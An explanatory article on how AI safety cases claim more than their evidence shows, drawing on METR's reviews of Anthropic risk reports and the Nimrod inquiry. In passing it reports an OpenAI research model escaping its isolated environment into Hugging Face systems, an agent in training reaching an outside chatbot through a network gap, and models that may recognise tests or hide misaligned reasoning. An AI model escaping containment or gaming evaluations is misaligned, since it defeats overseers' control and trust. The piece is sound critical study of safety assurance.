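# How AI safety cases overstate what their cited evidence establishes

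## What is a safety case, and when does it overstate its evidence?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways for decades. Since 2024, the companies that build the most capable AI models have also written them, or published documents that serve the same purpose under other names. These arguments are particularly prone to drawing conclusions that their test results don't adequately support, even if every result is correct.

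The most cited definition of a safety case comes from a British military standard, Defence Standard 00-56. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins et al., 2025) quotes the definition, which requires an argument that the system is "acceptably safe for a specific application" in a specific setting. "Acceptably" means that someone has decided how much risk is tolerable, since no one can promise zero risk. Because the application and setting are specific, a safety case cannot cover a system in general. If either changes, the safety case needs a new argument, or at least a reason why the old one still holds.

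### Claims, evidence and the premise between them

Practitioners usually break a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes facts a reader can trust. The argument is the rule that links the evidence to the claim. In a large safety case, the top claim splits into claims about components, procedures and operating conditions, and each branch ends in evidence. The argument is the easiest part for writers to leave out, because it is obvious to them. Every argument depends on a bridging premise, an assumption that must hold for the evidence to support the claim.

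Here is an invented example. A hospital wants to give its staff an AI assistant that answers questions about medicines. The supplier's safety case claims that the assistant is "safe for dosing questions", and the evidence is that it gave no dangerous answer to 300 test questions. The supplier then brings out a newer version that can search the web, and the hospital deploys the newer version on the strength of the same safety case. Written out, the argument runs:

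1. The assistant gave no dangerous answer to 300 test questions about dosing.
2. If the assistant gave no dangerous answer to those 300 questions, it is safe for the dosing questions that staff will ask.
3. Therefore, the assistant is safe for dosing questions.

Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2. But line 2 is the bridging premise, which the supplier never wrote down, and it contains several assumptions. The test questions have to resemble the ones that staff really ask, including those about premature babies and patients with failing kidneys. Whoever graded the answers has to be able to identify a dangerous one. Three hundred questions have to be enough to expose a rare but serious fault. Dangerous answers have to be the only way the assistant can do harm, which is doubtful, since a refusal in an emergency can also hurt a patient. Finally, the assistant on the ward has to be the same as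 the one tested. That last assumption held until the update. The newer version can take a dose from a web page that the older one couldn't read, so line 2 no longer holds, although line 1 is still true.

The update is realistic. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications run on models that another company maintains and may change without notice, so the owner of the application cannot freeze the version that the safety case describes. They also give deeper reasons why the older methods are harder to apply to AI. Engineers can test an aircraft control system against the specification they built it to, but nobody writes a full specification of a language model's behaviour, and developers discover what a model can do after they have trained it. There is often no settled right answer to grade against either, so evaluators compare the system with an existing one or measure a proxy (something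 easier to measure that stands in for what they care about). For all these reasons, a safety case for AI depends less on the evidence and more on the bridging premise.

Yet published work sometimes omits the premise altogether. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites a template for an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. In the template, the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests on evidence with no argument in between. The template's designers may have expected users to supply the reasoning. But "no risk" is about as strong as a claim can be, and a developer could fill in that part of the template with test results without explaining why they justify the claim.

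### A false conclusion, an unproven one and an overbroad one

If the hospital's new assistant misreads a web page and recommends ten times the right dose, it is dangerous, and the safety case's conclusion that it is safe is false. A false conclusion is the fault that people fear most and the one that accidents reveal.

Suppose instead that the new assistant is safe, perhaps safer than the old one. The supplier's conclusion is then true, but the supplier still has not shown it, because it tested different software. If the hospital's patients come to no harm, that is partly luck.

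If the questions were well chosen and the grading competent, the same 300 answers are sound evidence that the earlier version, without web search, gave no dangerous answer to 300 questions of a certain kind. That is worth knowing, but it is a narrower claim than "safe for dosing questions".

Unproven conclusions and overbroad claims overlap, since the part of a claim that goes beyond its evidence is unproven, but they have different remedies. A supplier with sound evidence for a narrower claim can immediately make that claim instead, and the hospital can decide whether it is enough (it might keep the older version, for instance). A supplier whose grading was unreliable has no supported claim to make instead and must test again. Both problems create a claim-evidence gap, which is the difference between a claim and what its cited evidence establishes. A safety case can have such a gap whether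 or not the system is safe.

A gap between the evidence and the conclusion matters even when the conclusion is true, because the hospital cannot tell whether it is true. The dangerous assistant and the safe one come with the same claim and the same 300 answers, so a reviewer who passes one will pass the other. Once the argument has passed, the supplier will probably use it again for the next version. In reviewing reports by the AI developer Anthropic, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has at times agreed with a conclusion while finding that the evidence did not establish it.

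*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an essay on assurance, uses an example to show how far a claim can go beyond its evidence. A charity runs an AI agent that handles donor records, and 10,000 tests produce no leak. The charity could report that nobody saw a leak in those tests, or that the model passed its evaluation. It could also claim that the system will not disclose donor information in deployment, or even that it cannot. Each claim needs stronger evidence than the one before, and much confusion comes from moving from "we did not see it" to "it cannot happen".

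The hospital supplier's claim is a prediction about deployment. In an inability argument, a developer makes a stronger claim, that a model is unable to do something. Lee and colleagues illustrate their definition with a typical claim of this kind, about what a model "cannot" do. Clean tests alone can't establish such a claim, however many there are, because they only sample behaviour. The charity could get closer to "cannot" by removing the agent's access to the records. A developer who says that a model lacks a skill has no comparable restriction to cite, so it has to argue that its testers tried hard enough to bring the skill out, with good prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Evaluators call that effort elicitation, and the argument needs another bridging premise, that the elicitation was adequate.

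### From Windscale to language models

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. Habli and colleagues describe the change as part of a move from compliance-based to goal-based regulation. In goal-based regulation, the regulator sets the goal and the operator chooses the means and must argue that they achieve it, whereas a compliance-based regulator prescribes the means and inspects whether the operator has used them. The reasoning was that developers and operators know their technology best, and that fixed rules lag behind a fast-changing industry. The drawback is that the party seeking approval also writes the argument for it.

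Other British industries adopted safety cases after disasters of their own. Offshore oil and gas did so after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988, and most recently high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people. People in some of these older fields also learned from failures that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise.

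Two 2024 papers applied the idea to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Clymer and colleagues described a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposed safety cases as one way to do so. According to Feakins and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda the same year and later wrote sketches and templates, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks, which are their policies for handling dangerous capabilities.

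Feakins and colleagues doubt that AI developers adopted the safety case method along with the name. In the older industries, a safety case begins with the design and is maintained until the system goes out of service. The AI version mostly starts after training, and developers argue that the model is safe because they looked for problems and found none. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument. The criticism is fair, but carelessness does not explain all of the difference. A developer cannot cite the design decision that kept out a capability if nobody understands how such capabilities arise. Developers can still cite some decisions, and Feakins and colleagues give the example of changing the training so that a model learns less about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

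Precedent from other industries is weaker support for AI safety cases than it looks. Clymer and colleagues introduced safety cases as a method that six industries in the UK use, and Buhl and colleagues likewise pointed to nuclear power and aviation. These examples show that the method is used, but not that it made those industries safer. Habli and colleagues, who favour the method, report that critics have found no robust evidence that it is effective as a way of regulating, and that in practice industries adopt it on "face validity", because it looks sensible. The method may well work, but an argument for AI safety cases that rests on their record elsewhere claims more than its evidence establishes.

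### Which documents do the work now

Few readers will come across an AI document called a "safety case", although Google DeepMind has published one for its Gemini 2.5 model. More often, the argument is spread across several publications.

A company's safety framework sets out the claim the company must be able to make. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". A model that reaches the "Critical" level must meet the same condition during development. Anthropic's policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, calls for an "affirmative case", which is effectively a safety case. It must identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals (goals their developers did not intend) and explain how the company has reduced those risks to an acceptable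 level.

Developers publish most of the evidence in a system card, which accompanies a model and lists its test results and safety measures. A risk report is closer to a complete safety case because it includes the developer's argument about how large the risks from its models are. Law has also begun to shape these publications. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

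When a safety claim is in one document and the test results are in another, the reasoning that connects them may appear in neither. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more broadly that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Her example is alignment testing, which is meant to show whether a model acts as its developers intend. Companies report scores on such tests, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to game them. The scores may be accurate, but no one has yet given a reason to think that a good score means a well-behaved model. Until someone does, Cotra considers talk of "auditing" safety claims premature.

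### The position in late 2026

In July 2026 an OpenAI research model escaped its isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Debate over what developers should have to show, and when, soon intensified. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and did not claim that the documentation would amount to one. It also acknowledged that making safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

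OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, explains which safeguards the company relies on from training through to release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, the review covers the safeguards as well as the model, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence falls short of the standard. During research the company relies on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once the public has access, much more depends on the model's own behaviour and on filters that block dangerous requests. The safety claim therefore changes, roughly from saying that the model cannot escape to saying that it behaves well with the public, and good evidence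 that it cannot escape does little to show that it will behave well.

One figure from the same document is easy to over-read. OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds, and the Japanese report put that number in its headline. The 35 seconds are counted from when a person or monitoring system gives the order to stop. On 20 September, an agent in training had found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and the job stopped about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI has since arranged for such jobs to stop automatically once monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The 35-second figure is presumably accurate, and OpenAI stated plainly what it measures. It supports the claim that OpenAI can stop a model quickly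 once it decides to, but not that an escape lasts at most 35 seconds, because it excludes the time it takes to notice the escape.

Some people in the industry now want safety cases to decide whether development continues. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes a plan under which a company that wants to deploy a model must argue convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company halts development until it has met their concerns. Westover opposes the plan, partly because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would fall back on unprincipled judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies would carry on as before with the auditors' approval.

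The last part is a forecast about institutions and could turn out wrong. The point about theory is harder to dismiss, since OpenAI concedes much of it by speaking of an aspiration. A developer can still argue that a weak model is safe because it lacks the dangerous skill, and with thorough enough testing that argument may be good. But it becomes harder to sustain with each more capable generation of models.

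## What did outside reviewers find when they checked an AI developer's risk reports?

Anthropic made an inability argument of this kind in its February 2026 Risk Report. One section covered automated research, the risk that a model able to do research and development by itself could speed up work on AI, or on something like weapons, to a catastrophic degree. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model. METR reviewed the section and published its findings in May. It agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

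METR wrote five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and in all five it accepted Anthropic's overall risk estimate. It mostly objected to the reasoning. The last review also disputed whether Anthropic was still below one of its own warning thresholds.

### The argument for Claude Opus 4.6

A developer would normally support an inability argument with capability evaluations, tests of whether a model can do something dangerous. Anthropic had such tests for autonomous work, but most had become saturated, meaning that recent models scored too close to the top for the tests to separate a capable model from a dangerous one. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic relied instead mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement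 for an "L4", an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, within three months. Respondents were to assume modest improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act on its answers). Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model met that threshold.

Written out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. None of the 16 staff believed that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.
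2. So Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate AI research and is not close to doing so.
3. AI research gives early warning for other kinds of research, so Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate those either.
4. A model that cannot fully automate research poses little risk of this kind.
5. So the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any domain is very low.

METR found something to object to in each of the first four lines.

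### What sixteen answers could establish

The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% had to tick the same box as one who put it at one in ten thousand. METR observed that answers to this question alone left the level of risk anywhere between 0% and 50%. Anthropic's conclusion was about the very bottom of that range, which respondents had no way to express. METR suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write in any percentage. It also listed the small sample as a minor weakness, but surveying more staff would not have narrowed the range.

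Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them by direct message and reported in the model's system card that some "had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold" while others became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic's explanation may well be right, because a "drop-in replacement" is an odd thing to forecast and people misread survey questions. METR worried that staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. But it had seen summaries of the exchanges, had no reason to expect that anyone had pressed the five hard, and called the issue minor.

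Following up only with these five could skew the result even without any pressure. People can misread a question in either direction, but Anthropic checked only the respondents whose answers implied more risk. If one of the other eleven had ticked "unlikely" while imagining a much harder threshold than Anthropic meant, nobody would have asked them to reconsider. Correcting only the mistakes that overstate risk makes the overall result imply less risk, even when every correction is sound.

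One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which is a reason to leave the answer out of the count. Yet the Risk Report stated: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. It would have been more accurate to say that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. The correction barely changes the risk estimate, but METR still graded the fault as significant, which is reasonable because Anthropic had misreported its main piece of evidence.

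METR's wording also shows that the original sentence would have meant little even if it had been true of all sixteen participants. "None of the participants believed" sounds as if all sixteen denied that the model met the threshold, but the survey recorded that fifteen put the chance below 50%. Someone who puts it at 45% doesn't believe that the model meets the threshold, but hasn't ruled it out either.

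Anthropic also left out a qualifier when it described the survey result in the Risk Report. The survey asked staff about "modest" improvements in scaffolding, but the report omitted the word "modest". Readers could conclude that staff had ruled out a drop-in researcher with any scaffolding, when the question covered only small changes. METR called this a slight overstatement and a minor issue.

The survey's wording leaned towards a reassuring answer. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stricter safeguards. The introduction described staff's answers as "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4". A label on the table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought the title and introduction could make staff somewhat more likely to give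 answers that ruled out ASL-4, and that the label could anchor them to a low view of the model, though it did not think it improper to state the survey's purpose. It rated this problem, too, as minor and recommended neutral wording.

METR was more concerned that people may not be able to answer such questions accurately at all. In a randomised trial it ran in 2025, experienced software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had slowed them down by 19%. The trial suggests that such answers are weak evidence in either direction, too weak for a claim that a risk is "very low". It gives no reason to suspect that Anthropic's staff underrated Opus 4.6, since the developers in the trial overrated the AI. METR especially doubted that people could judge the most a model might do with good elicitation if they had hardly used it. It asked Anthropic to report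 in future what access respondents had to the model, and for how long.

### From AI research to all research

Even if the survey had been faultless and the staff had been rightly certain that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior colleague, Anthropic would still have needed lines 3 and 4.

Anthropic called AI research its "early proxy" for research in general, and the domain its authors understood best. The proxy works only if automation reaches AI research before any other field in which it would be dangerous, so a single exception would break the argument. METR thought this assumption was probably correct, but that Anthropic should have argued for it explicitly. It said Anthropic could have supported the assumption with comparisons between AI and human experts in different fields, randomised trials of how much AI helps people in each field, and the impressions of specialists who had tried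 to automate their own work. For subjects in which the models were very poor, ordinary benchmark scores might be enough.

METR did not look into the question deeply because it lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. It also noted that the same Risk Report had two sections on chemical and biological weapons, which it had not reviewed and which might show that the risk of automation in that area was very low. Those sections may therefore have contained part of the missing argument, but it was Anthropic's responsibility to make the connection.

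Line 4 has held up less well. METR pointed out that AI could speed up AI research enormously without automating all of it. Its example was a company whose AI systems do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results, while people still choose the direction of the research. At such a company, no model has fully replaced the researchers, but progress could be fast enough to cause the dangers Anthropic had in mind. By October 2026 METR judged that AI was already accelerating progress at Anthropic, mainly by helping people rather than replacing them. That judgement concerned later models, so it doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was dangerous, but it does mean that the February argument left out the practical possibility of acceleration without full automation.

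### How METR graded the claims

METR assessed each major claim in three ways. *Adequacy of information* covers whether the developer explained its evidence clearly or left ambiguities that it could easily have removed by sharing more. *Analytical rigor* covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the developer was realistic about how strong that reasoning is. *Agreement with claim* is METR's own opinion of whether there is strong evidence for the claim, in the report or from other sources.

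It also graded each problem by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue introduces meaningful uncertainty about a claim, though METR does not think that it affects the key conclusion. A critical issue is severe enough that it probably does. If METR found nothing worse than minor issues, it rated the claim "sufficient" on that dimension. The updated version of the review gave these grades:

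| Anthropic's claim (shortened) | Analytical rigor | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key domains | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
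| The same would hold across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident, its reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

The second row states the premise that a model's inability to fully automate research is enough to make the risk low. Anthropic deserves credit for writing this premise down. METR agreed that the model could not fully automate research and that the risk was low, but it was uncertain whether the first claim was enough to support the second. It had concluded that the risk was low for different reasons.

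METR relied on evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, including by estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a person would need. The public had also been using the model for months, and there were no credible reports that it had substantially automated any dangerous field of science. Anthropic had privately shown METR some examples of the model's mistakes, an analysis of how its staff used the model, and scores from an index of general capability. METR found this material helpful but still insufficient. If METR had to rely on the evidence in the original Risk Report, it "would likely disagree" with the conclusion.

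METR called the report's evidence inadequate to establish its conclusion but recorded no critical issues, because that label depends on whether METR disagrees with the conclusion given everything it knows, including the results of its own tests. METR explained that without the evidence from outside the report, it would have requested much more information, and would have classified some issues as critical if Anthropic had not provided enough. A reader who judged the report's own evidence by the lack of critical issues would therefore greatly overrate it.

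The outside evidence also arrived late, because months of uneventful public use can accumulate only after a model is released. By the time METR finished its review in late April, it had good reason to think that Opus 4.6 lacked the capabilities Anthropic said it lacked. That does little to defend the argument as a basis for decisions in February, and the next model will start without such a record. The record also relies on a bridging premise, that if somebody had used the model to automate a dangerous field, others would have noticed and reported it. This is plausible for AI research and perhaps less so for secret work on weapons.

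### The sabotage and misalignment reports

METR's other reviews show a similar pattern in assessments of the risk that a model would itself act against the people using it. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on "sabotage risk" from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, as practice for reports that its safety policy might later require. Anthropic considered nine pathways to serious harm and concluded that the risk of a model's autonomous actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also argued that the assessment would apply to future models within a specified scope. METR agreed with the assessment of the risk. A team inside Anthropic also reviewed the pilot, and Anthropic largely agreed with both reviews.

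In February 2026, Anthropic wrote another sabotage report, this time for Opus 4.6, and again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report in March. It accepted the conclusion and thought Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

METR's main disagreement was about the alignment assessment, the set of tests Anthropic had used to look for bad behaviour. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. If a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it, good results are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. METR also knew of some misaligned behaviour that the assessment had not caught. All of it was of low severity, but METR took it as a sign that there might be similar behaviour nobody had detected. It recommended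 that Anthropic investigate evaluation awareness more deeply and look into whether the model hides misaligned reasoning.

METR again relied partly on events after the release, writing that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability. This kind of evidence is probably weaker for sabotage than for research ability, because a model that quietly did worse work on certain tasks might cause no incident, while one that could run a laboratory would be easy to notice.

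By August 2026, Anthropic's argument about misalignment had become much more elaborate. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for that month contains eight main claims on the subject, ranging from "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" to the claim that Anthropic had considered enough kinds of threat, and it combines several weaker arguments into a stronger one. The report also lists limitations, including the possibility that evaluation awareness was more common than Anthropic believed. METR had raised a similar doubt in March.

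In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their work as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Reviewers who have only the report can check whether its claims are consistent and whether the evidence, as described, would support them, but they can't easily find out, for example, that a survey respondent never answered the question. Mowshowitz (2026) summed up the outcome in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, saying that METR had questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

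### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report also had a new section on automated research. By then, Anthropic was considering more than whether a model could replace a researcher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the threshold in the policy Anthropic adopted in July. To meet it, the company must observe or expect progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the increase comes from AI automating the research, rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs. The new threshold partly addresses METR's objection about partial automation, since a company can cross it while people still do much of the work.

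In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR saw the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic then added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that progress on one leading indicator had sped up 1.97 times, and thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two".

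The public sentence accurately states Anthropic's best guess, but it misleads because the threshold is two. Readers of the public report would have thought the threshold had yet to be crossed, when according to the private report it might already have been. The survey was poor evidence for a strong claim. In August, Anthropic seems to have weighed its evidence sensibly in private but failed to convey the uncertainty in its public sentence.

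In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again accepted the larger conclusion, that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But it thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Both can be true, because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

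On the same day, METR published a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It drew on extensive private data, much of which Anthropic removed from the published version. As Brinsa reports, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how difficult the tasks were. METR also attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, a figure it called subjective.

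The estimates were too wide for anyone to say with confidence whether Anthropic was above or below a factor of 2, so "more than a factor of 2" would also have been an overstatement.

Brinsa also describes informal polls that asked Anthropic's staff how much the company's best internal model sped up their own work. The average answer in October was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and the polls didn't measure how fast models improve. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up instead of two days may still have to wait for a training run, and researchers may still learn nothing from it. If Anthropic had offered the poll as evidence about the threshold, the error would have been in the opposite direction from the February survey's.

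Anthropic soon told investors, in an amended prospectus, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the private evidence, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed it. Four days later Anthropic amended the prospectus again. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company had now determined that it met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

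A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. A reader could still mistakenly cite the system card as evidence that the company was below its threshold. The August wording calls for the same caution, because "not yet" describes only the present, while the policy also counts what Anthropic expects. A company could therefore truthfully write "not yet" when it had already met the threshold.

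### Anthropic's side

Most of these faults are public because Anthropic invited METR to look for them. Anthropic gave METR the survey's questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations and the detail about the respondent who never answered directly. Before METR's review began, Anthropic had also disclosed in the system card that five people first gave a different answer. It had answered more than two dozen questions for the earlier review of sabotage risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review of the February report, but it let METR publish it without redactions. In November Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions about acceleration matched his own, as Brinsa reports.

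Anthropic also planned to correct the February report. On 27 April, METR sent two versions of its review, one covering the report as it stood and one anticipating the corrections. METR dropped two issues from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to clarify that one respondent had not answered directly and to restore the word "modest". METR still recommends reading the original.

These easy corrections make Anthropic's description of the survey match the survey, but they don't address the objections to what Anthropic inferred from it. Anthropic can't find out whether a respondent meant 45% or 1% by rewording its description. It would have to ask again or rely on something better than a survey. METR recommended tracking measures that might give earlier warning, such as algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on the inputs to AI research.

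The original argument also has some merit. Anthropic limited it to "the time being" and warned that such assessments would probably become "substantially more ambiguous". Its staff also worked with the model and had presumably seen it fail at tasks a junior researcher could do. That experience may have been the real reason for their confidence, and it may have been a good reason. But readers of the report had only the survey, which recorded very little of what the staff knew because it had a single option for everything below 50%.

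### What one developer's reports show about the others

Anthropic made one claim about the whole industry in the February report, which was that the risk would also be very low if every developer had models and practices similar to its own. METR agreed with this claim, but Anthropic offered no evidence that other developers met the condition, and METR's agreement does not supply any.

The reviews' findings can also be overstated. They show that a developer can invite scrutiny, describe most of its evidence clearly, reach a conclusion that its reviewers share, and still fail to support that conclusion. They do not show how common this is, because all five reviews are by one organisation and concern one company, Anthropic, and several of its reports reuse the same kinds of argument. They also do not show that Anthropic argues worse than its competitors, because a company that publishes a long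 argument and shares its survey forms gives reviewers far more to criticise than one that publishes a table of scores.

Other readers have made similar complaints about Anthropic. Parv Mahajan, for example, agreed with its conclusions about the biological risk from Claude Opus 5 but called the reasoning "deeply flawed". Opus 5 had scored about as well as or better than Claude Mythos 5 on nearly every automated test, and Anthropic had not had time for studies with human participants. Anthropic still judged that Opus 5 was probably less dangerous, partly because an early version had done worse on one long biological task. Mahajan's criticism suggests that others share METR's standards, though it concerns the same developer.

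For other companies, METR has instead formed its own view of the danger. It assessed the risks of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before the model's release in November 2025 (METR, 2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such assessments may be more useful to the public than a critique of someone else's argument, but they do not test whether Google, Meta or OpenAI can support their own safety claims with their own evidence. To compare developers on that point, a reviewer would have to apply one rubric to a risk report from each, with similar access to the underlying material.

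## What did older industries learn from safety cases that claimed too much?

METR criticised arguments whose conclusions it believed. In older industries, investigators have found similar faults after accidents showed the conclusions to be false. One of the best-known examples is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British maritime reconnaissance aircraft.

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had touched a hot-air duct in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he traced the danger to design decisions going back to about 1969 and concluded that a competent safety case would have exposed it in time.

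### How the Nimrod passed

Regulations of September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft, and work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun the year before. The aerospace company BAE Systems carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) team responsible for the aircraft carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The whole exercise took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to Haddon-Cave's figures, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

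The safety case was supposed to list everything that could destroy the aircraft, with an assessment of each hazard and an explanation of what kept it under control. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The figures overlap because some hazards were both, including H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct.

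At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the job was finished. The review found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open. The MOD team accepted the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them. The MOD team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped draw up the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

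BAE Systems, QinetiQ and the MOD team had all nominally checked the aircraft. QinetiQ's signature and the MOD team's acceptance were evidence of safety only if both had examined BAE Systems' work. That bridging premise was false, so the safety case depended on BAE Systems' account of its own work, which was misleading. Haddon-Cave blamed QinetiQ and the MOD team for not reading the reports, which implies that they would have found the open hazards if they had.

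Haddon-Cave attributed the lack of scrutiny to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. To someone who already believes an aircraft is safe, closing an open hazard is a clerical task. The thirty years of flying were evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than they seemed for this particular hazard. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during mid-air refuelling. The permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, and the RAF had used the fleet much more heavily since the late 1990s. Most of the record therefore came from when the aircraft had different equipment or was used less heavily.

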